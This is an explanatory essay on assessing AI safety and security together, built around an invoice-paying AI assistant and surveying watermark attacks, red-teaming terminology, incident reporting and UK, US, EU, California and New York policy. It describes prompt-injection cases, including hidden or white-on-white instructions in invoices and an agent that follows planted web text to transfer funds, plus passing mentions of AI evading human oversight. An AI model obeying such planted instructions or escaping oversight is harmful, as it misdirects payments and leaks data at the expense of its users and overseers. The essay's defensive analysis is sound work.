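AI researchers face the same conflict between openness and secrecy as the nuclear industry whenever they break a defence and have to decide what to publish.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three watermarks they attacked because the code was public, and they put a demonstration of their method online. This warned developers and governments not to expect too much of watermarks, but it gave the same information to people who want to remove them. Without openness, the warning would have been weaker. Meng and colleagues could test 14 of their models only because other teams had released them. Outsiders could not check the best figures for adversarial logit pairing because its inventors did not release the networks that produced them.

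Cryptographers' partial answer is to publish the method and keep only the key secret. Anthropic does this with its watermark. Outsiders can study the general approach and look for faults, but they can't check a particular text without the key.

The detector is harder to deal with, because people need to use it. If anyone can use it, readers can check suspicious articles, but adversaries can also check whether their edits have removed the watermark. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* generally requires free public access to the detector wherever the public may see the content. It also tells developers to protect the detector if uncontrolled access could endanger the watermark, and recommends limiting how often someone can use it.

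For plain text, the code lets developers restrict the detector to verified experts. The stated reason is that unreliable results might mislead people, and the restriction must end when better methods become standard. In practice, this also keeps the detector from most attackers. But a teacher or a local newspaper may have to apply for access, while a well-prepared deceiver can paraphrase the text without needing to consult the detector.

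Developers could be more open about failure rates. In both explanations of its watermark, Anthropic says that editing can remove it, but doesn't give the share of texts that the detector still recognises after light editing, paraphrasing or translation. Those figures would help an editor decide how much weight to give a negative result. An attacker would learn very little from them, since Anthropic has already said publicly that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

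## What would a joint risk assessment do differently?

Qi and colleagues ask risk managers to state their aims for both safety and security, to judge each protective measure separately with and without an adversary, and to watch for measures that help one aim and harm the other. They don't say who should do this, in what order, or how good a system must be before anyone uses it. A company could take these three principles and fill in the other steps from safety engineering and other work on AI risk.

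Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its accounts mailbox and pay invoices. Working alone, an accounts team would probably try the assistant on old invoices and count the mistakes, while a security team would probably check the passwords, the servers and the connection to the bank. Both might overlook the need to test an invoice with a hidden sentence telling the assistant to pay a different account. The assistant could obey that sentence without misreading anything and without anyone breaking in.

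Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe a very similar failure in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. An agent (an AI system that acts by using other software) retrieves web text containing an instruction to transfer funds, and follows the instruction. The researchers, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, argue that the standard score for software flaws is not enough here, because a weakness in one component can lead to user harm elsewhere in the system.

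### Conditions first, then harms

Before looking for risks, the company should write down the conditions in which the assistant is meant to work. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows this step from work on self-driving cars, where engineers call the description an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the snow. The company might decide that the assistant will handle invoices in English and in pounds, from suppliers on an approved list, while accounts staff are at work, and that a person will handle everything else.

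Khlaaf's template has assessors consider the application, the people involved, how trouble could enter, characteristics protected by law, and the assets at stake. They must consider all five, even those that don't look like a source of risk. For example, an assistant that reads only English may cause foreign sole traders' invoices to be paid late, which assessors could miss if they skipped protected characteristics as irrelevant to invoices.

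The company should also consider unintended uses, such as an employee asking the assistant to pay a friend's made-up invoice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations don't list such misuses systematically. They add that developers have no standard way to record which product depends on which, or who is responsible where two products meet. The assistant may combine one firm's model with another firm's software and a bank's payment service, so the company needs to settle both points in its contracts.

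Next, the company lists the harms, leaving their causes for later. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, separates harms from entry points because one harm can come about through several entry points, and one entry point can lead to several harms. Its grid has five entry points and seven kinds of harm, which gives 35 combinations.

An established technique called a hazard and operability study can help find the harms. Assessors take each thing the system does and apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. For payments, the assistant might not pay, or might pay too much or too little. After listing these possible harms, the assessors ask how each could happen by accident and how someone could cause it deliberately.

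| Harm | Accidental cause | Adversarial cause | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong account | The assistant misreads an account number on a blurred scan | A sender plants false bank details or a hidden instruction | Finance director |
| The company pays too much | The assistant misses a decimal point and reads £1,250.00 as £125,000 | A supplier hides text telling the assistant to add a fee | Finance director |
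| A supplier goes unpaid | The assistant files a real invoice as spam | Someone floods the mailbox with fake invoices | Purchasing manager |
| Private e-mail leaves the company | The assistant attaches the wrong conversation to a reply | A sender tells the assistant to forward contracts | Privacy officer |

A joint assessment gives each harm one owner, whatever the cause. If the finance director owned only mistakes and the head of security owned only attacks, each could assume that an unexplained payment was the other's problem. The owners keep the table in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues say the register should also record the assumptions behind each entry, how the assessors found it, and what has changed since.

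### Combining the causes

The two columns of causes call for different arithmetic. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, explain this with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure and branches down to the accidents that could cause it, while an attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and branches down to the steps that could achieve it. Where any one of several causes is enough, a fault tree combines their probabilities:

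P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose the assistant misreads the account number on 1 invoice in 10,000, and the company's own record of the account is out of date for 2 in 10,000. The company would then accidentally pay the wrong account for about 3 invoices in 10,000, or roughly seven times a year. Eliminating the misreadings would reduce these errors by a third.

An attack tree instead takes the highest value, on the assumption that an attacker will choose the best route. If a hidden instruction works in 2% of attempts and a forged letter about new bank details works in 10%, the value is 10%. Blocking every hidden instruction would not change that, so the company should deal with the forged letters first. A joint assessment can put both trees under the same harm, but the sum of all four numbers would mean very little.

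### Choosing controls

Some controls work against both accidents and attacks. The company could require a person's approval before the assistant pays more than £2,000 on one invoice or £10,000 in one day. This would limit the damage from a missed decimal point as well as from a planted instruction. It is a small-scale version of what Qi and colleagues say security must do where failure would be catastrophic, which is to keep the harm within bounds even in the worst case.

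The limit has to be in the payment system. If it is only in the assistant's written instructions, an attacker who can override those instructions can also override the limit. This illustrates the paper's point that security can be a precondition for safety.

An attacker can also adapt to the limit. Someone who knows the figures could send five false invoices for £1,900 every day and collect £190,000 in 20 working days. So the company needs a second control for attacks, such as having staff phone a number already on file to confirm any new bank details. That call would also catch some honest mistakes.

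Kolb and colleagues use four categories for how safety and security measures affect each other, and the assistant offers an example of each:

- **Reinforcement:** the payment limit reduces losses from both mistakes and fraud.
- **Dependency:** the limit prevents costly mistakes only as long as nobody can tamper with it.
- **Independence:** a better scanner reduces misreadings but makes no difference to a forged letter.
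- **Conflict:** if the company freezes all payments whenever an e-mail looks suspicious, anyone who can send a suspicious e-mail can stop it paying its suppliers.

The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. The company can mostly avoid its own conflict by holding back only the suspicious invoice. The security team could easily miss this option if it chose the freeze without asking the people who deal with suppliers.

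### Two tests and two pass marks

The assistant needs one test for accidental errors and another for attacks. Qi and colleagues don't suggest pass marks for either. Ziosi and colleagues say that risk managers in older industries set such criteria before assessing risks. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

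Developers of the most advanced AI more often use capability thresholds, adding protections once a model can do certain things. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how. The company can set its acceptable error rate more easily, based on the money it could lose. If it accepts one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices, it should expect about two a month. With the £2,000 limit, those two would cost at most £4,000.

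| | Error test | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers send | 3,000 past invoices, chosen at random | Anything an outsider could send by e-mail |
| What they assume | Nobody is trying to deceive the assistant | The attacker knows the controls and changes tactics, but has no employee's password |
| Pass mark | No wrong payments | No money reaches an unapproved account and no private e-mail leaves the company |
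| When to repeat it | When the model or the mix of invoices changes | When the model or the controls change, or someone publishes a new technique |

If the testers find no wrong payments among 3,000 random invoices, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they find one, they would need to check about 4,750 invoices in total, with no further mistakes, to be equally confident. The attack test has no such formula, so the register should record who the testers were, how long they spent and what they tried. A good result on one test shouldn't make up for failing the other.

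The company might prefer a looser standard, such as requiring the system to make no more mistakes than the clerk who used to do the job. Ziosi and colleagues call the difference in risk from a chosen baseline "marginal risk", and warn that developers choose very different baselines. If a company compares each new version only with the last one and tolerates 10% more mistakes each time, the error rate can almost double after seven versions, although no single comparison looks alarming.

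### One team or two?

A joint assessment doesn't require a single team. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) identifies seven methods that combine safety and security, and distinguishes those that assess the two in sequence from those that don't.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against completely merging safety and security work. They report that no unified method had been widely adopted, and they attribute this to how engineers work. Security teams are often small, so they can't attend every meeting a large safety team holds. One method, in which both groups brainstorm together, takes a lot of time and assumes that every participant is competent in the subject. Security patches can also arrive faster than the teams could redo a combined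 analysis.

They propose that each team work in its own way and exchange information at set points. In the invoice case, the two teams could meet after listing the causes, before choosing the controls and after the tests. At the second meeting, someone would notice the trouble with freezing all payments. This arrangement also lets the security team keep some details to itself. Johnson and Kelly point out that an attacker can learn where a system is weak from a full written argument for why it is safe.

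For AI agents, the case for involving both safety and security specialists is fairly strong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says cybersecurity practitioners are skilled at analysing real systems and demonstrating weaknesses. It warns that a threat model may be too abstract to act on without them, or too narrow to anticipate new threats if they build it alone.

### Khlaaf's alternative: security inside safety

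Khlaaf would organise the assessment differently. She defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and includes threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability among hazards, so a safety assessment can contain the security analysis. Security specialists still build their threat models, but the results go into the same list as everything else that could cause harm. Her paper is dated March 2023, more than a year before the one by Qi and colleagues, although it was posted to the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

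This works only if the assessors have defined the operating conditions first. Khlaaf considers assessing the risks of a general-purpose model "intractable" without them, because the model has so many possible uses. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. An assessment for paying invoices would not cover using the same model to answer customers' legal questions.

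Her method gives each hazard a number from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and a letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for likelihood. The company might give a rating of 3C (major, occasional) to a £20,000 payment to the wrong account. The payment limit might reduce the severity to minor, changing the rating to 4C. Assessors keep adding protections and recalculating until they have removed all the risk they consider undesirable.

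The likelihood letters are estimated from past records, so they suit accidents better than attacks. A C for hidden instructions could be out of date as soon as somebody publishes a more effective attack. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating likelihood for AI systems is an unsolved problem and leaves it outside her paper. The company would therefore still need the separate attack test, even if it put both results in one list.

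Khlaaf's approach has a clear advantage for harms that involve neither a fault nor an attacker. Suppose the assistant pays every valid invoice on the day it arrives, as the company asked, and leaves too little in the bank for wages. A team that looked only for errors and attacks could miss this harm. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its designers intended, because the intended behaviour can itself cause harm.

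A joint assessment risks reducing security to a few entries in a safety list. Johnson and Kelly observe that safety engineering is the older field and often takes precedence, which leads people to oversimplify security. A list of harms to the outside world could also omit the theft of a model, which may hurt only its owner at first. Khlaaf guards against this by including the owner's assets among her five subjects. Giving a security specialist the authority to add to the safety list probably matters more than whether the security work is part of that list or separate from it.

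#### Why methods for hardware don't fit

Khlaaf also objects to AI researchers borrowing methods designed for hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers using this method go through a machine part by part, asking how each could fail and what would happen next. It suits parts that break at random, because engineers can measure how long they usually last. Software fails because of its design rather than wear, so it will fail again in the same circumstances until somebody changes the design. Looking at one part at a time also misses failures that arise from how the parts interact.

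A German supplier may write £1,250 as "1.250,00", which the invoice assistant could read as £1.25. If the assistant misreads all of that supplier's invoices, which make up 2 of the 2,000 it receives each month, its overall error rate is still only 1 in 1,000, which the company has said it can accept. The error test is useful for measuring how often the assistant receives invoices it can't handle, but the testers should also look for a pattern in the mistakes.

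Unlike those who reject the hardware method, Ziosi and colleagues include it among the established techniques for finding sources of risk, though they note that complex, general-purpose AI strains such techniques. For a payment system with a few well-defined parts, it could still help to ask what happens if the scanner or the bank connection breaks down, but this would be a poor way to find out what the model might do.

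### What counts as red-teaming?

Khlaaf also objects to the term "red-teaming" as used in AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI researchers use the term for searching a language model for harmful outputs, after which the developer updates the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing. She worries that calling it red-teaming makes the work sound more rigorous than it is and so gives people a false sense of safety.

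Qi and colleagues noticed that early red-teaming of language models seldom included the kinds of attack that security researchers commonly study. They ask red-teamers to state their threat model, since testers have to behave like determined criminals if the aim is to stop them.

Three people asked to red-team the invoice assistant could reasonably do three different jobs. One might send it legitimate but awkward invoices, such as ones with handwritten corrections or two currencies. Another might plant instructions in attachments and refine the ones that nearly work. The third might stage a fake theft and time how long the accounts staff take to notice and call the bank. If a report's only finding is "red-teaming found no serious problems", readers can't tell which of these was done.

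The advice from Qi and colleagues is easier to follow, since the AI field is unlikely to give up the word. A stated threat model would distinguish the awkward invoices from the planted instructions, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the staff. A useful report would state both the threat model and whether the exercise tested the model alone, the model with its controls, or the people who have to respond.

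"Threat modelling" is similarly ambiguous. Ziosi and colleagues note that in cybersecurity it means identifying threats to a system, while people who manage the risks of advanced AI sometimes use it to mean identifying threats that a system poses to society. A company that buys a "threat model" of its assistant should check which kind it is getting.

### Reporting what goes wrong

Even a careful assessment will miss some risks, so companies also need to learn from incidents, including those at other companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that the framework lacks information that security specialists need. The article gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.

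They propose that every report have the same basic fields, including what happened and who was harmed. Reports of attacks would have extra fields, such as the type of weakness the attacker used. There would also be a clear process for turning a safety report into a security report, because people often don't know at first whether an attacker was involved. Alternatively, the OECD could leave security reports to a parallel system compatible with its own.

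The paper contrasts a traffic camera with a trading agent. The camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined the wrong person. The trading agent allegedly transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone entered fraudulent prompts. Anyone can describe the camera's mistake openly. With the agent, the person handling the report has to know how easy the trick is, which other products share the weakness and how many attackers already know about it. A public warning helps defenders if many attackers know, but if few do, it is better to keep the weakness secret until developers have fixed it.

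Neither field's form would therefore work for every incident. A security form would require the wrongly fined driver to give details of an attack that never took place, and the authors fear that such requirements would obscure what matters in reports about human rights or robot injuries. A general form would record that the agent lost money, but not the information others need to prevent similar thefts.

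In the invoice case, a bookkeeper might report a payment to the wrong account as a misreading. Two days later, a colleague finds white text on a white background in the PDF. The report then needs the extra fields, and the company should restrict who can read the report until the software firm has dealt with the weakness. Allowing the opposite change would also make sense, for example when a suspected fraud turns out to be a blurred scan.

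Some researchers still separate safety and security. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, but covers only safety and rights incidents. It leaves out cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that the two kinds of incident can be related. That limit is reasonable for a study, but a reporting system with the same limit would exclude the white-text case.

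Incident reports are better for finding possible causes than for estimating how common those causes are. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that attracted the most attention rather than the most frequent or serious ones. The company could use these reports to add rows to its table, but not to choose its pass marks.

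### A common list of risks

Shared reports are easier to compare if everyone uses the same names for the same problems. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) offers a list of such names. It covers 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 more specific variants, as well as 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies describe these risks.

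The list helps testers plan tests that combine an attack with a harm. For example, they can check whether each jailbreak technique makes a model produce each kind of harmful content. For the invoice assistant, the planted instruction clearly fits under "indirect prompt injection", which is listed under the objective "goal hijacking".

Accidents fit the report's numbered list less well. The report says that harmful content is not necessarily the result of an attack, yet the list puts all 25 kinds under one of the 19 attacker objectives. Hallucination, in which a model makes something up without anyone trying to cause it, therefore appears as a variant of an attack technique. A misread invoice total would probably go under "Hallucinations / Misinformation", so a manager who counted incidents by objective would record the mistake as an attack. The numbering is also inconsistent, since technique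 1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix.

Cisco compares its framework with four alternatives on seven points. It gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven and the other four a total of three. But its report acknowledges a substantial gap in the first release, which doesn't fully match the objectives to controls. The company with the invoice assistant could use the list to name its risks, but would have to look elsewhere for ways to address them.

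### Does joint assessment work better?

There is little evidence that assessing safety and security together finds more problems or reduces harm. Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 methods for modelling the two together and concluded that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood". Most methods merged older diagrams for faults and attacks. None added a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of the trade-off between them. Researchers had tried many of the methods on small examples, such as the locked door or a tyre-pressure sensor.

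Tests of joint methods on real projects have had mixed results. Johnson and Kelly cite a study that applied one such method, an extension of a widely used safety analysis, to a real case in the car industry. The method was most useful while engineers were still working out the concept, and had significant limitations after that.

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to providing evidence for AI agents. They used other AI models to attack an NVIDIA research assistant in an isolated environment, and report finding new risks specific to agents. They also published records of 10,796 runs. But they split the runs into a security part and a safety part, and in each compared the assistant with and without defences. The comparison can show whether the defences worked, but not whether separate safety and security teams would have missed the new risks. Both companies involved also sell AI products or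 protection for them.

Researchers could compare separate and joint assessments directly by planting the same known faults and weaknesses in several copies of an invoice assistant. Some copies would go to separate safety and security teams, some to merged teams, and some to separate teams that meet at set points. The researchers would count the problems found under each arrangement, the hours spent, and how often a safety fix caused trouble for security or vice versa. The hours matter because joint work can be slow. Johnson and Kelly mention one method for weighing competing design goals that typically takes four days.

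## How far have governments and developers joined the two?

Governments and developers have been combining safety and security without waiting for that kind of evidence. By late 2026 the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules that cover both dangerous behaviour by the most advanced AI models and the theft of their weights. The policies of three leading developers also cover both. The British and American institutes whose founding helped prompt the paper dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and their governments mostly use "security" to mean something other than what Qi and colleagues meant.

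### A new name for the British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

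Kyle's reasons were partly economic. The government wanted people to trust AI enough to use it, and hoped this would help the economy grow. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

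Some observers thought the timing suggested other motives. MacKenzie points out in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised AI safety efforts at a summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's remarks to earlier calls not to be risk-averse about AI.

Most of the criticism was about one sentence, which said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through its own institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction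 could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

The government replied that bias had never been a priority for the institute. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, likewise said the institute had focused on security from the start.

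The record only partly supports this. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The staff may have spent little time on bias, and Hogarth was in a position to know. But the government had publicly made bias part of the institute's work and later publicly removed it, so Birtwistle had good reason to call it a change.

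None of the British documents mentions the paper, and Kyle uses "security" differently from the way it recommends. Every example in the press release is a harm that people might do to others using AI. Under the paper's definitions, most of these are safety matters, even though criminals would cause them. The institute's usage was once closer to the paper's. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the institute's early definitions of AI safety and AI security were compatible with theirs.

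### What the institute studies in 2026

Despite its name, the AI Security Institute still studies many problems that involve no attacker. It describes its main research areas as a series of questions, which would fall under the paper's definitions as follows.

| Research area | Question, in short | Under the paper's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyberattacks? | Mostly safety |
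| Safeguards | How well do current protections prevent misuse? | Mostly security |
| Alignment | How reliably do AI systems behave as intended? | Safety |
| Control | How can people oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned? | Safety |
| Autonomy | Can systems copy themselves or evade control? | Safety |
| Human influence | How could AI change people's views? | Safety |
| Societal resilience | How can society cope as critical sectors adopt AI? | Safety |

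The list doesn't show how the AI Security Institute divides its staff or money, but the institute's published work covers a similar range. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects, from a fund that had grown to £27 million with partners' help. That spring it published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It also tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

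The AI Security Institute uses methods from both safety and security. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, it has more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, but these often miss the full extent of a model's abilities, so specialists in hacking and AI also work with the model to find its limits. For the risk of AI escaping human control, the institute borrows fault trees and other techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries.

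Its early tests of help with crime were closer to the average case. Officials wrote requests for technical help, such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors, and varied the wording to make a large set. An automated judge then sorted the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. According to the agenda, each test was a single exchange in text, so the results can't show how much help a persistent criminal would get.

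Ministers have also used the word "security" to cover some kinds of accident. Answering for the government in December 2025 when asked about superintelligence, Lloyd (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that risks with "serious security implications" included loss of control of autonomous systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went further in October 2026, announcing that the government would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses. If the Bill is used this way, a cyber security law will cover a problem that the paper lists under safety.

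The institute's most prominent warning of 2026 was also about safety. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read from a letter by the institute. In it, the institute said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

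Bias has not returned as a separate subject, since none of the six risk areas in the research agenda is about it. Birtwistle's specific objection therefore still stands, but the renaming did not limit the institute to studying criminals and hackers.

How much this work can achieve depends on developers' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. A developer can therefore decline either kind of test.

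### The American institute loses both words

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

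He gave the centre a narrower list of risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre was also to investigate foreign influence through AI systems made by America's adversaries, and to oppose burdensome regulation abroad. NIST (2025), its parent agency, described the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

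Carvao (2025) saw this as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The word "demonstrable" supports that reading, because it could exclude a danger that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. But the centre kept some of the work that matters to the paper's argument. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the guardrails of Claude Fable 5 during the dispute of June 2026, which was a security test in the paper's sense.

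The centre has since changed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre then had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

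In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later the government had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard to compare American practice with the paper's advice, because outsiders can't tell whether the testers also check how easily someone could jailbreak a model or steal it. Qi and colleagues wanted risk managers to state their aims openly, and an unpublished framework doesn't meet that request.

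### National security or the security of AI?

National security and the security of AI systems overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, it harms both. If a teenager jailbreaks a homework app to make it swear, he has broken a guardrail, but the country is no less safe. If a terrorist gets help from a freely downloadable model that never had guardrails, national security suffers although nobody attacked the AI.

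Kyle and Lutnick mostly used "security" to mean national security, but some of their requests also fit the paper's meaning. Kyle wanted the institute to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, whose responsibilities include the cyber security of AI, and Lutnick wanted foreign systems checked for backdoors. Neither put attacks on domestically made AI systems first in his list of priorities.

Qi and colleagues feared that legislators who hear "AI safety" might overlook attackers. The new vocabulary could cause the reverse mistake. A hospital manager who hears that Britain has an AI Security Institute might assume that someone is checking whether her chatbot can be tricked into revealing patients' records. The institute tests leading models, and nothing in its agenda suggests that it would examine her chatbot.

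The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, thought the British change could harm national security. It interpreted the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that the models bring their own cyber vulnerabilities. In the paper's terms, the government would be pursuing national security with poorly secured tools.

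Heidy Khlaaf, whose risk assessment template treats security as part of safety, developed this argument with Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025). They wrote that societies had spent decades settling how much risk to accept from nuclear and defence systems, and that AI companies and some AI safety organisations had replaced those thresholds with weaker, vaguer ones, citing an arms race as justification. Khlaaf and West wanted military AI to meet the existing standards and the public to decide democratically how much risk was acceptable.

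Khlaaf and West's criticism goes further than that in the paper by Qi and colleagues. A government could name both aims, as the paper recommends, and still let a developer set very low standards for each. But established thresholds such as aviation's are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can yet measure how often it fails catastrophically. Khlaaf and West would presumably answer that a system whose failure rate nobody can measure should not guide weapons.

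Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw less of a conflict. He told MacKenzie that safety and security "go hand in hand", and he cared less about "the title above the door" than about whether the work continued.

### The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union names both safety and security in the title of its rules. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including with adversarial methods, and reduce "systemic" risks. They must also report serious incidents and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

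A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its three chapters is called "Safety and Security" and contains ten commitments. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

The fifth commitment is about the model's behaviour. Developers promise safety measures such as filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. These measures must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training. The code therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of safety, as Bengio and colleagues' glossary does and the paper does not. This difference should not matter to the paper's argument, because the code states the requirement explicitly.

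The sixth commitment covers theft and unauthorised access. A developer must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and non-government outsiders. This is a written threat model, much as Qi and colleagues asked for. The developer must then protect the model's weights against those attackers, for example by limiting who can access them.

Most of the other commitments apply to both safety and security. Before releasing a model, the developer has to judge whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, taking its safety and security measures into account together. The developer then describes both sets of measures in a single report to the European Commission's AI Office.

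Suppose a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. If its guardrails stopped every attacker who uses the public website, the risk would look small under the fifth commitment alone. But someone who stole the weights could remove the refusal training and run the model without the filters, so the developer can't call the risk acceptable until it has also considered how likely such a theft is. This procedure applies the paper's claim that security can be a precondition for safety.

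The code protects model weights mainly because of what a thief could do to others. It exempts a developer from the sixth commitment if anyone can already download a model that is at least as capable, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing new, so the theft would add little risk to the public. But the owner might still lose a valuable secret, and a model that an intruder has tampered with could still harm the people who rely on it. The code also contains little about other items on the paper's security list, such as attacks that overload a service until nobody can use it.

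The code also requires developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the authorities within five days. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten if someone dies. The duties behind the code took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

### California and New York

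California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

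The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition therefore covers both misuse and accidents. The developer must also describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

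In California, developers must report theft or modification of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If a criminal group copied a model but had not yet used it, the European code would call for a report within five days, while California's provision on weights would not apply. California's limit seems a mistake from the point of view of both safety and security, because a warning is most useful before the thieves have hurt anyone.

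New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had broader wording. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a "safety and security protocol". It also counted the theft of model weights as an incident if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, which they did in early 2026.

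As amended, New York's act requires developers to publish a framework much like California's, covering catastrophic risk and the protection of weights. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the state will enforce it.

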